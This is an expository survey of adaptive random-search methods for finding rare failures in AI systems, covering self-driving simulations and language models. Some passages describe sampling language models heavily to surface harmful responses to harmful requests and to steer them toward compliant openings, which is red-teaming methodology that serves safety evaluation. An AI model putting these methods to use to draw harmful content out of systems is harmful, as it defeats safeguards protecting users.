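# Randomised search for rare failures in AI systems by adaptive sampling

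## What a rare failure region is and why plain sampling misses it

Rare-failure search methods look for the inputs or outputs on which an AI system fails, when those cases make up a very small part of everything the system can receive or produce. Random testing seldom hits such cases, so these methods sample in rounds. They draw a batch of cases, measure how close each one came to failure, and draw the next batch nearer to the closest ones. The idea predates its use on AI. Stochastic region contraction, a random search that repeatedly shrinks the region it samples from, dates from 1991, and between 1999 and 2007 statisticians and engineers developed related methods that also measure how probable a failure is. Researchers have since applied both approaches to driving software, neural networks and language models.

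### The space, the score and the failure region

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a self-driving car crossing a four-way intersection while a second vehicle comes through. Each run starts with four numbers, which give each vehicle's speed and distance from the intersection. Another 92 numbers describe the error in the car's sensor, four for each of 23 time steps. The space is the set of all possible lists of these 96 numbers. The simulator draws from it according to a known distribution, in which the starting values are uniform between fixed limits and the sensor errors follow a bell curve. Without the sensor errors, the space has only four dimensions and is easy to picture.

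A search also needs a score and a threshold. The score is a number computed for each sample that measures how close it comes to failure, and a sample counts as a failure if its score is at or above the threshold. Wang and colleagues record the smallest distance between the two vehicles during the run, where zero means a collision. This distance shrinks as samples get closer to failure, so negating it gives a score that rises, with a threshold of zero.

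A language model that answers one fixed prompt fits the same description. The space is now the set of all possible responses. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) give each response x a score R(x), usually from a learned evaluator, and count the response as a failure when R(x) reaches the threshold. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a judge, meaning a classifier or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Their judge gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they set the threshold at 0.75. A judge can be wrong, so a search guided by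 one will find outputs it wrongly counts as failures along with the real failures.

A failure region is a connected set of inputs or outputs on which the system fails, meaning that small moves can lead from any point in it to any other without passing through a safe case. A system may have several failure regions. For example, a car braking behind another might collide when it arrives fast and the other is slow, and also at a very different pair of speeds, with only safe runs in between. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), which studies this kind of braking, the failure region is a small patch near the edge of the sampled space, where ordinary sampling puts few points. For text, whether responses are connected depends on which edits count as small moves, so the number of failure regions among a model's responses partly depends on convention.

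A peak, or local maximum, is a point from which no small move raises the score. A score with more than one peak is multimodal. A failure region normally contains at least one peak and may contain several. Other peaks are near-misses that stay below the threshold, and no small change turns them into a crash. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that complex autonomous systems can have many such local optima, and prefer algorithms that can escape them.

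### Finding one failure, finding them all, measuring the risk

People who search for failures want different things. Some need a single failure, to prove that the system can fail at all; Corso and colleagues' term for this is falsification. A developer who means to repair the system wants every failure region, since a fix for one may leave the others untouched. A regulator or insurer may care mostly about the probability of failure. (Corso and colleagues also list the search for the most likely failure, which sits between falsification and the probability estimate.)

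A method can do very well on one of these aims and badly on another. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation by adding noise to its estimate of where a nearby vehicle was. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the noise, caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the runs that came closest to a crash, caused a collision in 3.1%, or nine runs. Each of these two methods had already used 1,000 training runs, so they save fewer runs over random noise than the figure of 300 suggests. Warner and colleagues found that the stress-testing agent was prone to repeating a single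 pattern of failure, while the diffusion model's collisions were more varied and more likely to arise from ordinary noise. Adaptive stress testing is therefore better for finding one crash. Diffusion-based sampling is more informative for finding all the failure regions, though nine collisions are far too few to show that no region is missing.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods in general tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) proposes estimating the failure probability, which also serves the other aims because the estimate requires finding where the failures lie. This works only for regions the sampling reached, since a region that no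 sample entered adds nothing to the estimate or to the list of failures. Missing a region that holds 1% of the failure probability barely changes the estimate, but it may leave the worst crashes off the list.

### Searching inputs and searching outputs

A search over inputs changes what the system receives, such as the prompt or the starting speed. A search over outputs keeps the input fixed and examines the different outputs the system can produce at random. Angell and colleagues criticise safety evaluations of language models for concentrating on inputs and taking only one or a few responses to each prompt. They gave 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable next token. When they sampled 10,000 random responses to each of the same requests, 74.0% of the requests drew at least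 one harmful answer.

The two kinds of search also differ in where the distribution comes from. For outputs, the model's token probabilities determine the probability of each response. For inputs, somebody has to build the distribution from expert knowledge or data, and the resulting failure probability is only as good as that choice. Wang and colleagues set their sensor noise at a level that would produce a reasonable number of failures, so their collision rates are not estimates for any real road. Warner and colleagues treat their noise distribution as an upper bound, representing the worst sensor that the safety specification would allow. If an attacker picks the inputs, no distribution of ordinary use applies.

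### What plain sampling costs

Naive Monte Carlo, the simplest method, estimates the failure probability p by drawing N independent samples from the original distribution and dividing the number of failures by N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is p, and its variance is p(1 − p)/N.

What matters for a small p is the error relative to p. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, gives the reason: an estimate of zero would look excellent in absolute terms for any tiny p, and it would be useless. The relative error e is the standard deviation divided by p:

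e = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(pN))

For small p the factor 1 − p is almost 1, so e² ≈ 1/(pN), and therefore

N ≈ 1/(p e²)

If p is one in a million and the relative error is 10%, N is 1/(0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million samples. Halving the error takes four times as many. The expected number of failures in the sample is pN, and a 10% error requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. Only about 3/p samples, or three million in this case, are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

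To get reference values for their intersection, Wang and colleagues ran naive Monte Carlo on a computer cluster for three weeks, separately for each direction from which the second vehicle could arrive. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formula to their counts.

| Second vehicle arrives from | Runs | Collisions | Collision rate | Relative error | Runs needed for 10% error |
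|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3% | 130,000 |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1% | 1.1 million |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0% | 4.6 million |
| South | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1% | 69 million |

About a thousand collisions each from the east, west and south give an error of about 3% per direction, but collecting them took 64 times as many runs from the south as from the east.

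With a smaller budget, plain sampling usually finds no failures, so the estimated failure probability is exactly zero (a zero estimate). *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives an example from structural engineering, with a true failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Of 30 naive Monte Carlo experiments with 4,000 samples each, about 96.7% found no failures and returned zero. An experiment that finds one failure is also inaccurate, since its estimate of one in 4,000 is about 17 times the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, because the many zeros and few large overestimates average out to p.

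Naive Monte Carlo has advantages that more sophisticated methods can lose. The number of samples it needs depends only on the failure probability p, not on the number of dimensions or failure regions, and it samples each region in proportion to that region's actual probability.

Whether a one-in-a-million failure deserves this much effort depends on how often people use the system. OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT users sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that occurs in one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times daily. Liu and colleagues make this argument for their own work. The user base has since grown, and CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's products had more than a billion active users. The calculation assumes that one in a million is the average failure rate over all messages, not the rate on a single prompt. A service with one million queries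 a day and the same failure rate would see one failure a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any particular day is 63%.

### Sampling where the failures are

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, the proposal distribution, in which failures are common, and then reweights the samples to recover the original probability. Write P(x) for the original probability of a sample, Q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and f(x) for a function that is 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing:

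p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x)

The average of f(x) times the weight P(x)/Q(x), over samples from Q, is an unbiased estimate of p, provided Q gives some probability to every failure that P can produce. Suppose a response has probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ under the original language model and 10⁻⁴ under a version altered to misbehave. Its weight is two millionths. If ten responses from the altered version include four failures, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 millionths, the estimate is their sum, ten millionths, divided by ten, or one in a million. Ten samples are too few for a reliable estimate, and are used here only to show the arithmetic. As Corso and colleagues show, the ideal proposal is P restricted to the failures, which would give the exact answer with no variance, but constructing it requires already knowing p.

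The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. The usual formula is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the four failures above, that is 10²/(1 + 4 + 9 + 16), or about 3.3. With weights of 1, 1, 1 and 97, it would be barely above 1, because a single response would determine nearly the whole estimate. Corso and colleagues treat an effective sample size far below the actual one as a sign of a bad proposal. A high effective sample size is weaker evidence of a good proposal, because if there are two equally probable failure regions and all the samples fall in one, the weights can be equal while the estimate is half of what it should be.

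Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) reaches rare samples through small random changes. It proposes a change to the current sample, then accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the chain of samples follow a chosen distribution in the long run. The Metropolis–Hastings rule divides the chosen distribution's value at the new sample by its value at the old one, corrects for any asymmetry in the proposals, and accepts the change with probability equal to the resulting ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. Because the rule uses only this ratio, the chain can follow the original distribution restricted to failures without anyone knowing the failure probability p. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies this to text by cutting a response at some token, letting the model write a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the result, with a bias towards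 unusual values of the property under study. Successive samples resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent ones. A chain of small changes may also take very long to get from one failure region to another when it has to pass through non-failing samples between them.

### Why the score must rise before the failure

Every adaptive method in this family needs a score that rises as samples get closer to failure. If the score is only pass or fail, all safe samples tie and keeping the best tenth of a batch means keeping a random tenth, so the search has no more guidance than naive Monte Carlo until it finds a failure. Multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones by copying the samples that pass each of a series of rising score levels, and a pass/fail score gives it no intermediate levels. For collisions, distance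 is a natural score because it separates a run that misses by one metre from one that misses by fifty. Text is harder to score, because a judge with a five-step scale can give 0 both when the model refuses firmly and when it nearly complies.

A search's score can rise without the search getting closer to a failure. Two cars passing in adjacent lanes come very close on every run, so a search that rewards closeness will collect such runs even if no small change to them ever produces a collision. The real failure may lie among runs with a lower average score, and a search that has already narrowed its sampling to the passing cars will not sample those runs again.

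## 1973 to 1994: random search that shrinks its own region, and when it converges

### Shrinking on a fixed schedule

Luus and Jaakola (1973), in *Optimization by Direct Search and Systematic Reduction of the Size of Search Region*, gave chemical engineers a way to search for the best settings of a process. Their method draws random points in a box centred on the best-scoring point so far, moves the centre to the best of the new points, shortens every side of the box by the same factor, and repeats. It needs no slopes or equations, so the process can be a black box that takes in numbers and returns a score.

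The user chooses the shrinking factor beforehand, so the box shrinks at the same rate whatever the samples show. If each round takes 5% off every side, the box has about 1% of its original width after 90 rounds. The factor also limits how far the box can travel, because the centre moves by at most half the current width in each round. With a 5% reduction, these moves can add up to ten times the original width. If the width halves every round, they add up to at most the original width, and only if the best point lies at the edge of the box each time. A box that shrinks too fast can therefore stop before it reaches the peak.

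Gopalakrishnan Nair (1979), in *On the convergence of the LJ search method*, proved that the method converges on problems without constraints. This does not guarantee that it finds the highest peak, because a box that settles on a lower one has also converged.

### Stochastic region contraction

Stochastic region contraction (SRC) uses its samples to determine how far to shrink the search region. It came out of work by Berger and Silverman (1991), *Microphone array optimization by stochastic region contraction*, on finding the best spacing and amplification for a row of microphones, often in a confined space. They looked for the design with the mildest worst case. The function they had to minimise has hundreds or thousands of local minima, so a method that only moves downhill from a random start would most likely stop at a poor one.

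SRC starts with a box that covers the whole space and runs the following loop:

1. Draw random points in the box and compute the score of each.
2. Keep the best few.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains the points kept, and make it the new search region.
4. Stop if the box is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

Suppose the space is a square with coordinates from 0 to 100, and the ten best of 500 points have first coordinates between 31 and 58 and second coordinates between 12 and 40. The new box measures 27 by 28, or about 7.6% of the original area, so another 500 points will cover it 13 times as densely. If the second coordinate had no effect on the score, the best points would be scattered along its whole range. The box would narrow in the first direction and stay wide in the second, whereas shrinking it by a single fixed factor would narrow both directions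 by the same proportion.

The drawback is that SRC can't return to any region a contraction has cut off, because each box lies inside the one before. A Luus–Jaakola box can drift outside its earlier boundaries because its centre moves.

### How much computation it saved

In their journal paper, Berger and Silverman compared SRC with simulated annealing, a random search that always accepts a better point and sometimes accepts a worse one, less and less often as it proceeds. They reported that SRC was 30 to 50 times as fast. Silverman had made stronger claims earlier. In 1989, in *A Microphone Array System for Speech Recognition*, he claimed globally optimal solutions in far less time than annealing "would have taken". A year later, in *A Microphone-Array System for Speech Recognition Input*, he put the speedup at almost a hundredfold. The journal paper's figure is the safest, but it comes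 from the method's inventors, and the speed of annealing depends heavily on how quickly the user makes it stop accepting worse points. The claim of global optimality is more doubtful than the speedup, because a shrinking box gives no information about peaks it has excluded.

SRC's other early use was locating a person speaking in a room. Sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, and the pattern of delays depends on the talker's position. In *An Algorithm for Determining Talker Location using a Linear Microphone Array* (1990), Silverman tried two ways of scoring candidate positions, using eight microphones in a line. The first estimated each delay separately and scored how well a position fitted the estimates. This score usually had a single peak, so ordinary hill climbing could find it, but echoes and repeating sounds often corrupted the delay estimates. The second measured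 directly how well the recordings matched under the delays of each candidate position. This score had many peaks but gave much better locations. SRC made it practical to search, using about a tenth of the computation of a coarse-to-fine grid search with almost no loss of accuracy.

That test was also easy because it had one loud talker and little background noise, and it counted any answer within a 20 cm by 1 m rectangle as correct. Silverman had not yet studied competing talkers, which would correspond to several separate failure regions.

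Do, Silverman and Yu (2007), in *A Real-Time SRP-PHAT Source Location Implementation using Stochastic Region Contraction*, returned to the problem with a large array and recordings of real talkers. Their score, steered response power, measures how much sound the array picks up when a computer aligns its microphones on a given point. It too has many local maxima, and a full grid search was too slow to run in real time. SRC cut the computation by a factor of more than 100, again with almost no loss of accuracy. On the web page for his code, *Acoustic source localization using SRP-PHAT*, Do (2009) claims a factor of more than 1,000 over a full grid search.

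Both figures can be right, because the number of evaluations a grid needs depends on its spacing. In a room 4 m by 4 m by 2 m, a 5 cm grid has 256,000 points and a 1 cm grid has 32 million. A random search that needed 3,000 evaluations would use 85 times fewer than the coarse grid and more than 10,000 times fewer than the fine one. The small loss of accuracy is a finding that carries over better to other problems. It shows that contraction can find the right peak among many when the space has only two or three dimensions and the main peak is broad enough to hit.

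### How many points the first round needs

Whether SRC finds the right peak depends mostly on the first round. Call the area around a peak in which the score rises towards it the peak's basin, and suppose it fills a share v of the space. One random point misses it with probability 1 − v. J independent points all miss it with probability

(1 − v)^J

For a 99% chance of at least one hit, this must be no more than 0.01, which gives

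J ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − v)

For small v, that is about 4.6/v. If the basin is one fifth as wide as the space in each of d dimensions, v is 0.2 to the power d, and the requirement grows quickly:

| Dimensions | Share of the space in the basin | Points for a 99% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 113 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 574 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2,876 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 14,389 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | about 45 million |

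The basin's width matters as much as the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, finding a basin half as wide as the space takes only about 4,700 points.

Hitting the right basin is also not enough, because a point near its edge may score lower than many points on broad, lower hills, and the contraction then discards it. Suppose only the inner part of the basin, half as wide in each direction, scores well enough to survive. In three dimensions that part fills 0.1% of the search region, and the first round needs about 4,600 points instead of 574.

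Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, derived the same formula as a stopping rule ten years before SRC appeared in print. They added that a lower limit for v is seldom known in problems that call for random search. An acoustics engineer could measure the width of the peak with a test talker, but someone looking for an unknown failure in a driving program has to guess v, and the 99% holds only if v is at least as large as the guess.

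Once a search is inside the right basin, extra dimensions add far fewer evaluations. Solis and Wets ran an adaptive local search on a simple bowl-shaped function, starting at distance 1 from the bottom and stopping within 0.001 of it. The search needed an average of 73 evaluations in two dimensions and 408 in ten, or roughly 40 per dimension in both cases.

SRC behaves similarly on a simple peak. Suppose the score falls with the square of the distance from the centre of a cubic box, and SRC keeps the best 100 of 10,000 points. In three dimensions, the smallest box around those points is about a quarter as wide as the old one, so five rounds shrink the box to a thousandth of its original width. In ten dimensions, the best 1% of the volume is a ball so wide that it touches the walls of the box. A hundred points from that ball rarely come near its edge, so the new box is about three quarters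 as wide as the old one, and reaching a thousandth takes about 25 rounds. Shrinking the box therefore takes five times as many points in ten dimensions as in three, while the first hit takes about 78,000 times as many for the basin in the table.

Later variants also use a confidence calculation to set the sample size in rounds after the first. *Global optimization through randomized group search in contracting regions* (2016) draws enough points in each round for the best one to estimate the true optimum within a set accuracy and confidence, then builds the next region from the neighbourhoods of a few top points. Confidence about rank alone requires few points. With 459 uniform points, the best has a 99% probability of lying in the top 1% of the region, in any number of dimensions. But in ten dimensions the top 1% can extend from one side of the region to the other, so a high rank is poor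 evidence of being near the peak.

### What guarantees convergence

Solis and Wets proved that a random search finds the best score, to within any chosen tolerance, if it meets two conditions. It must never replace its best point with a worse one, which is easy to arrange. And it must not ignore any part of the space for ever. To state this exactly, write μ_k(A) for the probability that sample k falls in a set A. For every A with positive volume, the product of all the chances of missing it must be zero:

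(1 − μ_1(A)) × (1 − μ_2(A)) × (1 − μ_3(A)) × … = 0

For the proof, let A be the set of points whose scores are within the tolerance of the best. The chance that the search has not entered A after k samples is at most the product of the first k factors, which tends to zero. Once the search enters A it stays there, because it never replaces its best point with a worse one.

The theorem does not cover targets with zero volume. Solis and Wets give the example of a function equal to x² everywhere except at x = 1, where it drops to −10. Random sampling will never land on exactly that point, so no method of this kind can find the true minimum. For the same reason, these methods cannot find a failure that occurs only at one exact real number.

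Blind sampling satisfies the condition, since every factor equals 1 − v for a region that fills a share v of the space. SRC violates it at its first contraction. For a region outside the second box, each of the J points in the first round contributes a factor of 1 − v and every later sample contributes a factor of 1, so the product stays at (1 − v)^J however long the search runs. This is the same expression as in the first-round calculation, because SRC can sample an excluded region only during that round. With 10,000 points in ten dimensions and a basin one fifth as wide as the space, the chance of missing the basin permanently is 99.9%.

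A search that breaks the condition loses the guarantee, though SRC can still succeed, as its acoustic results show. Solis and Wets write that for any search confined to part of the space, it is not difficult to construct a function that traps it away from the best region. They also write that local search converges if, from any point it can reach, the next step has at least some fixed chance of getting closer to the best region by some fixed distance. A score with convex level sets meets this condition, provided the step size cannot shrink to nothing. Convex level sets means that the points above any given score form a single region without dents, which rules out a score with several separate peaks.

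An obvious repair is to keep drawing some samples from the whole space. One uniform point per round is enough to make the product zero. But far from the current box, this amounts to blind sampling with a small fraction of the samples. Solis and Wets describe a similar repair for one of their own algorithms and call it impractical because convergence will generally be very slow. Devroye (1978) had already shown, in *Progressive Global Random Search of Continuous Functions*, that a search can move its effort gradually towards the global minima and still provably converge.

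The algorithm that did best in Solis and Wets's tests drew starting points uniformly from the whole space and ran a local search from each. It reached the known minimum of Hartmann 6, a standard test function with six variables, after an average of 158 evaluations over 20 runs, and never needed more than 185. Each restart is independent of the previous basin, which preserves the convergence guarantee, and the local search shrinks the region. These counts make the method look somewhat better than it is, because each run stopped when it reached a minimum the experimenters already knew. In an ordinary optimisation problem nobody knows when to stop. Solis and Wets cite an argument by Dixon that any number of samples leaves an unsampled patch where a smooth function could have its global minimum. Stopping is easier in a search for failures, which can end as soon as a score reaches the threshold.

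### Pure adaptive search

Zabinsky and Smith (1992) used pure adaptive search to study how fast an adaptive search could be if it never excluded any better points. It draws each new point uniformly from all the points in the space that score better than the current one. The region it samples shrinks at every step and may consist of several separate pieces.

The number of steps follows from a short calculation. Rank all points by score and write a for the share of the space that is better than the current point. The next draw is equally likely to land at any rank within that share, so it multiplies a by a random number between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a number averages −1, which means that ln(a) falls by 1 per step on average. As Yee (2003), in *Pure Adaptive Search in Global Optimization*, sets out, the expected number of steps to reach a region of relative volume a is

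1 + ln(1/a)

and the variance is ln(1/a). Blind sampling needs 1/a draws on average. For a target that fills one millionth of the space, pure adaptive search takes about 15 steps, give or take four, and blind sampling takes a million draws.

For continuous problems, the step count grows in proportion to the dimension. Zabinsky and Smith assume that the score cannot change faster than some fixed rate, so the peak cannot be arbitrarily thin. If a score changing at this maximum rate across the whole space would change by 100 times the tolerance, the expected number of steps is at most 1 + 4.6d in d dimensions, or 47 in ten. Blind sampling in ten dimensions could need as many as 100¹⁰ draws.

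This ideal search works equally well when the failures lie in separate regions. It draws each point uniformly from everywhere that scores better than the current point, so the first failing point is equally likely to come from anywhere in the combined failure regions. A region that holds 1% of their total volume would be the first one found in 1% of independent runs.

Pure adaptive search is difficult to carry out because each draw must come from the points that beat the current one, and nobody knows where those points are. The obvious method is to draw from the whole space until a better point appears. When only a share a of the space is better, this takes 1/a draws on average, which eliminates the saving in draws. Yee shows that pure adaptive search reproduces the sequence of record scores that blind sampling would set, without the draws in between. The number of blind draws needed for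 k records grows roughly like e to the power k, so fifteen records would take about three million draws.

SRC can be seen as an approximation of this that uses a box in place of the set of better points, because drawing uniformly from a box is trivial. Some of the box holds points that are no better, which wastes samples, but taking more samples can make up for that. More samples can't make up for better points that may lie outside the box, because the search never samples there again.

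### Approximating the ideal with a random walk

Romeijn and Smith (1994), in *Simulated Annealing for Constrained Global Optimization*, describe pure adaptive search as a theoretical construct with no known efficient implementation. They approximate it with Hide-and-Seek, an algorithm that replaces the uniform draw with a random walk. From the current point, the algorithm picks a random direction and draws a candidate uniformly from the whole line through the space in that direction. It always accepts a candidate with a higher score, and accepts one whose score is lower by D with probability e^(−D/T), where T is the temperature.

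The temperature sets how closely the walk keeps to high-scoring points. Romeijn and Smith chose it so that, if the walk ran long enough at that temperature, a point drawn from it would beat the best so far with 99% probability. For a hill that falls off smoothly in d dimensions, their rule is

T = 2(f* − f) / c

where f* is the highest possible score, f is the best found so far, and c is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom stays below 99% of the time. In ten dimensions c is about 23, so the temperature is about 9% of the remaining gap. The walk would then accept a drop of a tenth of the gap about 31% of the time. The algorithm recalculates T only when it finds a new best point, so it cools as fast as the search makes progress.

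Hide-and-Seek keeps the convergence guarantee. A single step can reach any part of the space, not just nearby points, and a 1992 theorem by Bélisle shows that the scores converge to the global maximum however fast the temperature falls to zero. The guarantee does not limit how long convergence takes, since a small, distant region may be reachable at every step but very unlikely to be reached.

Romeijn and Smith tested how the effort grows with dimension on one function, with 10 runs for each dimension. The number of record scores rose almost linearly, from 23 in five dimensions to 118 in 25. This matches the theory of pure adaptive search, but the count leaves out the evaluations between records, which can be far more numerous. On one two-dimensional function, the best version of the algorithm needed about 900 evaluations to set fewer than ten records.

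The clearest failure came on Hartmann 6, the function that Solis and Wets's restarts had solved in every run. It has only four local optima, but each is a sharp peak, and a walk that climbs the wrong one can escape only by accepting one very large drop or a long series of small ones. The version with the adaptive temperature missed the global optimum in 7 of 20 runs, and a version that never accepted a worse point missed it in 5 of 20. The difference is too small to rank them, but there is no sign that accepting worse points helped here. The temperature rule also requires the highest possible score f*, which is normally unknown, and the version that estimated it from the samples did less well than hoped. A search for failures could use the threshold in place of f*, because it does not need to climb any higher.

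### When contraction can be expected to work

The formula and the theorems suggest that a shrinking search depends on four conditions. The first is that the basin must be wide enough for the first round of samples to hit. The failure region itself can be tiny if the score rises towards it from far away. For example, a collision that occurs in one run in a million may be easy to find if near-misses surround it.

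As in every adaptive search, the score must also rise towards the peak, and here it must rise enough that points in the right basin outrank points elsewhere. Smoothness alone is not a good enough reason to choose a score. In Silverman's talker experiments, the score with the single peak often gave the wrong position.

The search works best when a failure depends on only a few dimensions. The self-driving simulation of Wang and colleagues has 96 input numbers, and if a basin were one fifth as wide as the space in every one of them, the first round would need about 6 × 10⁶⁷ points. If the collision depends on only three of the numbers and the other 93 can take any value, the basin fills 0.2³ of the space, and 574 points are enough again. A failure that needs many small sensor errors in a row is similarly easy to find only if most of the individual errors can vary freely. The number of inputs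 that must take particular values at the same time is therefore a better guide to how hard a system is to search than the total number of inputs.

Finally, the score should contain little noise. Many AI systems behave differently when run twice on the same input, and keeping the best samples favours those that scored high by chance. Among 574 ordinary points with independent, bell-shaped errors, the luckiest will score about three standard deviations too high. A real peak that rises only two standard deviations above its surroundings could score lower than that point, and the box would then shrink around the wrong place. Averaging nine runs of every point cuts the errors only to a third. Devroye's 1978 method includes a version for scores that cannot be measured exactly, with a proof that it converges, and Devroye and Krzyzak (2002) specifically study random search with noisy scores. A constant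 bias is harder to handle, because averaging does not remove it. In a room with strong echoes, a reflection can briefly produce the highest score, and a search that finds the global maximum will then report the wrong position.

### When the space consists of text

A box is useful only if nearby coordinates represent similar things, and text does not come with such coordinates. Language models number their tokens, but the numbering is arbitrary, so tokens 500 and 501 may be a comma and a surname. There is therefore no reason to expect the smallest range containing the tokens of the best responses to contain more other good tokens than any other range of the same size. One could convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and draw the box there. But a random point in that box does not generally correspond to any text, so one would have to convert it back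 into words before scoring it.

*Pure adaptive search for finite global optimization* (Zabinsky, Wood and colleagues, 1995) extended the theory to spaces made up of separate items, where any probability distribution can replace volume. If blind sampling finds the best-scoring items with probability p, pure adaptive search needs at most 1 + ln(1/p) steps on average. If every response that reaches the threshold counts as equally good, p is the model's failure probability, and an ideal adaptive search would find a one-in-a-million failure in at most about 15 steps on average. For a given p, this bound does not depend on the length of the response or the number of tokens the model can choose from.

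The first-round formula applies in the same way. If one response in 1,000 starts to comply with a harmful request, and the score can rise further only from those responses, sampling about 4,600 responses gives a 99% chance of drawing at least one of them.

As before, the difficulty is in making each improving step. Zabinsky and colleagues point out that a search which improves at every step cannot take more steps than there are different scores. With a judge that gives five possible scores, like the one Angell and colleagues used, that means at most five steps. But if 99.99% of responses get the lowest score, finding the first better one by ordinary sampling takes 10,000 responses on average. Zabinsky and colleagues also analyse a weaker version of the search, which they consider closer to practical algorithms, where a step may only equal the current score. Its expected number of steps in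 this example is also 10,000.

For text, the closest equivalent of a box may be the set of all responses that begin with the same tokens. Its size is easy to compute as the product of those tokens' probabilities, and the model can sample from it by continuing the text. Shrinking the region around the best responses is harder. If one of them begins with "Sure" and another with "Step one", the smallest such set that contains both is the whole space. Keeping only the responses that begin with "Sure" shrinks the space but permanently excludes every failure that begins another way.

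A search can avoid this choice by making the openings of the best responses more probable while leaving all the others possible. The box then becomes a probability distribution that changes from round to round. Solis and Wets's condition still applies, and leaving every opening possible is not enough to satisfy it. Suppose an opening starts with a 1% probability, which halves after each round of ten responses. The probability never reaches zero, but it falls so fast that the search has about an 82% chance of never producing that opening.

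## 1999 to 2007: methods that also measure how likely failure is

A contracting search can end in a box with many failures without showing how probable those failures were under the original distribution. Suppose SRC stops with 200 points in its last box, and 60 of them fail. If the original distribution put a thousandth of its probability in that box, spread evenly, the failures there have a probability of about 3 in 10,000. If it put a billionth there, the probability is about 3 in ten billion. The 200 points look the same in both cases. An engineer who recorded the box's boundaries can calculate its original probability separately, but the resulting estimate of failure probability still leaves out any failures in the regions that earlier contractions cut off.

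The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting also concentrate their samples near the best ones, but they track how far they have moved from the original distribution. The cross-entropy method does this with a weight on each sample, and splitting uses the share of samples that pass each score level.

### The cross-entropy method

In 1997, Reuven Rubinstein published an adaptive algorithm for estimating the probabilities of rare events in random networks. By 1999 he had turned it into the cross-entropy method, which can also be used simply to search for high scores. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) explains both uses.

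Within a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, such as bell curves with an adjustable mean and width, the cross-entropy method looks for the one closest to the ideal proposal. This ideal, the original distribution P restricted to the failures, is g(x) = P(x) f(x)/p, where f(x) is again 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere. The distance from g to a candidate Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average log-ratio:

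D = Σ g(x) ln [g(x)/Q(x)] = Σ g(x) ln g(x) − Σ g(x) ln Q(x)

Only the last sum depends on Q, and p enters it as a constant factor. The best Q is therefore the one that maximises

Σ P(x) f(x) ln Q(x)

and the unknown p has dropped out. To estimate this sum from samples of an earlier proposal, the method gives each sample xᵢ its importance weight wᵢ. It then picks the Q with the largest Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) ln Q(xᵢ). Statisticians know this as weighted maximum likelihood, which is the standard way to fit a distribution to data except that some data points count for more than others.

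If failures are rare, the first batch contains none, and there is nothing to fit. The method therefore begins with an easier target, the elite samples, meaning the best-scoring fraction of the batch. It runs as follows:

1. Use the original distribution as the first proposal.
2. Draw N samples from the proposal and score them.
3. Set a level at the score that the best 1% to 10% of them reach. If this is above the failure threshold, use the threshold.
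4. Fit a new proposal to the samples at or above the level, by weighted maximum likelihood.
5. If the level is still below the threshold, return to step 2. Otherwise draw a fresh and larger batch from the new proposal and compute the importance-sampling estimate.

De Boer and colleagues tested this on a small network with five links of random length, whose average lengths were between 0.1 and 0.4. The rare event was that the shortest route across the network was at least 2 units long. With 1,000 samples a round and the best 10% as elites, the level rose from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. A last batch of 100,000 samples gave a probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Naive Monte Carlo needed 100 million samples for the same accuracy and took about 2,000 times as long.

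The fitted proposal also shows that the failures, which are long routes through this network, come mostly from the first two links. The average length of the first link rose from 0.25 to 1.69 and that of the second from 0.4 to 1.90, while that of the third rose only from 0.1 to 0.13.

### One round by hand

For a bell curve, weighted maximum likelihood has a simple solution. The new mean and variance are the weighted mean and variance of the elite samples:

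μ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ
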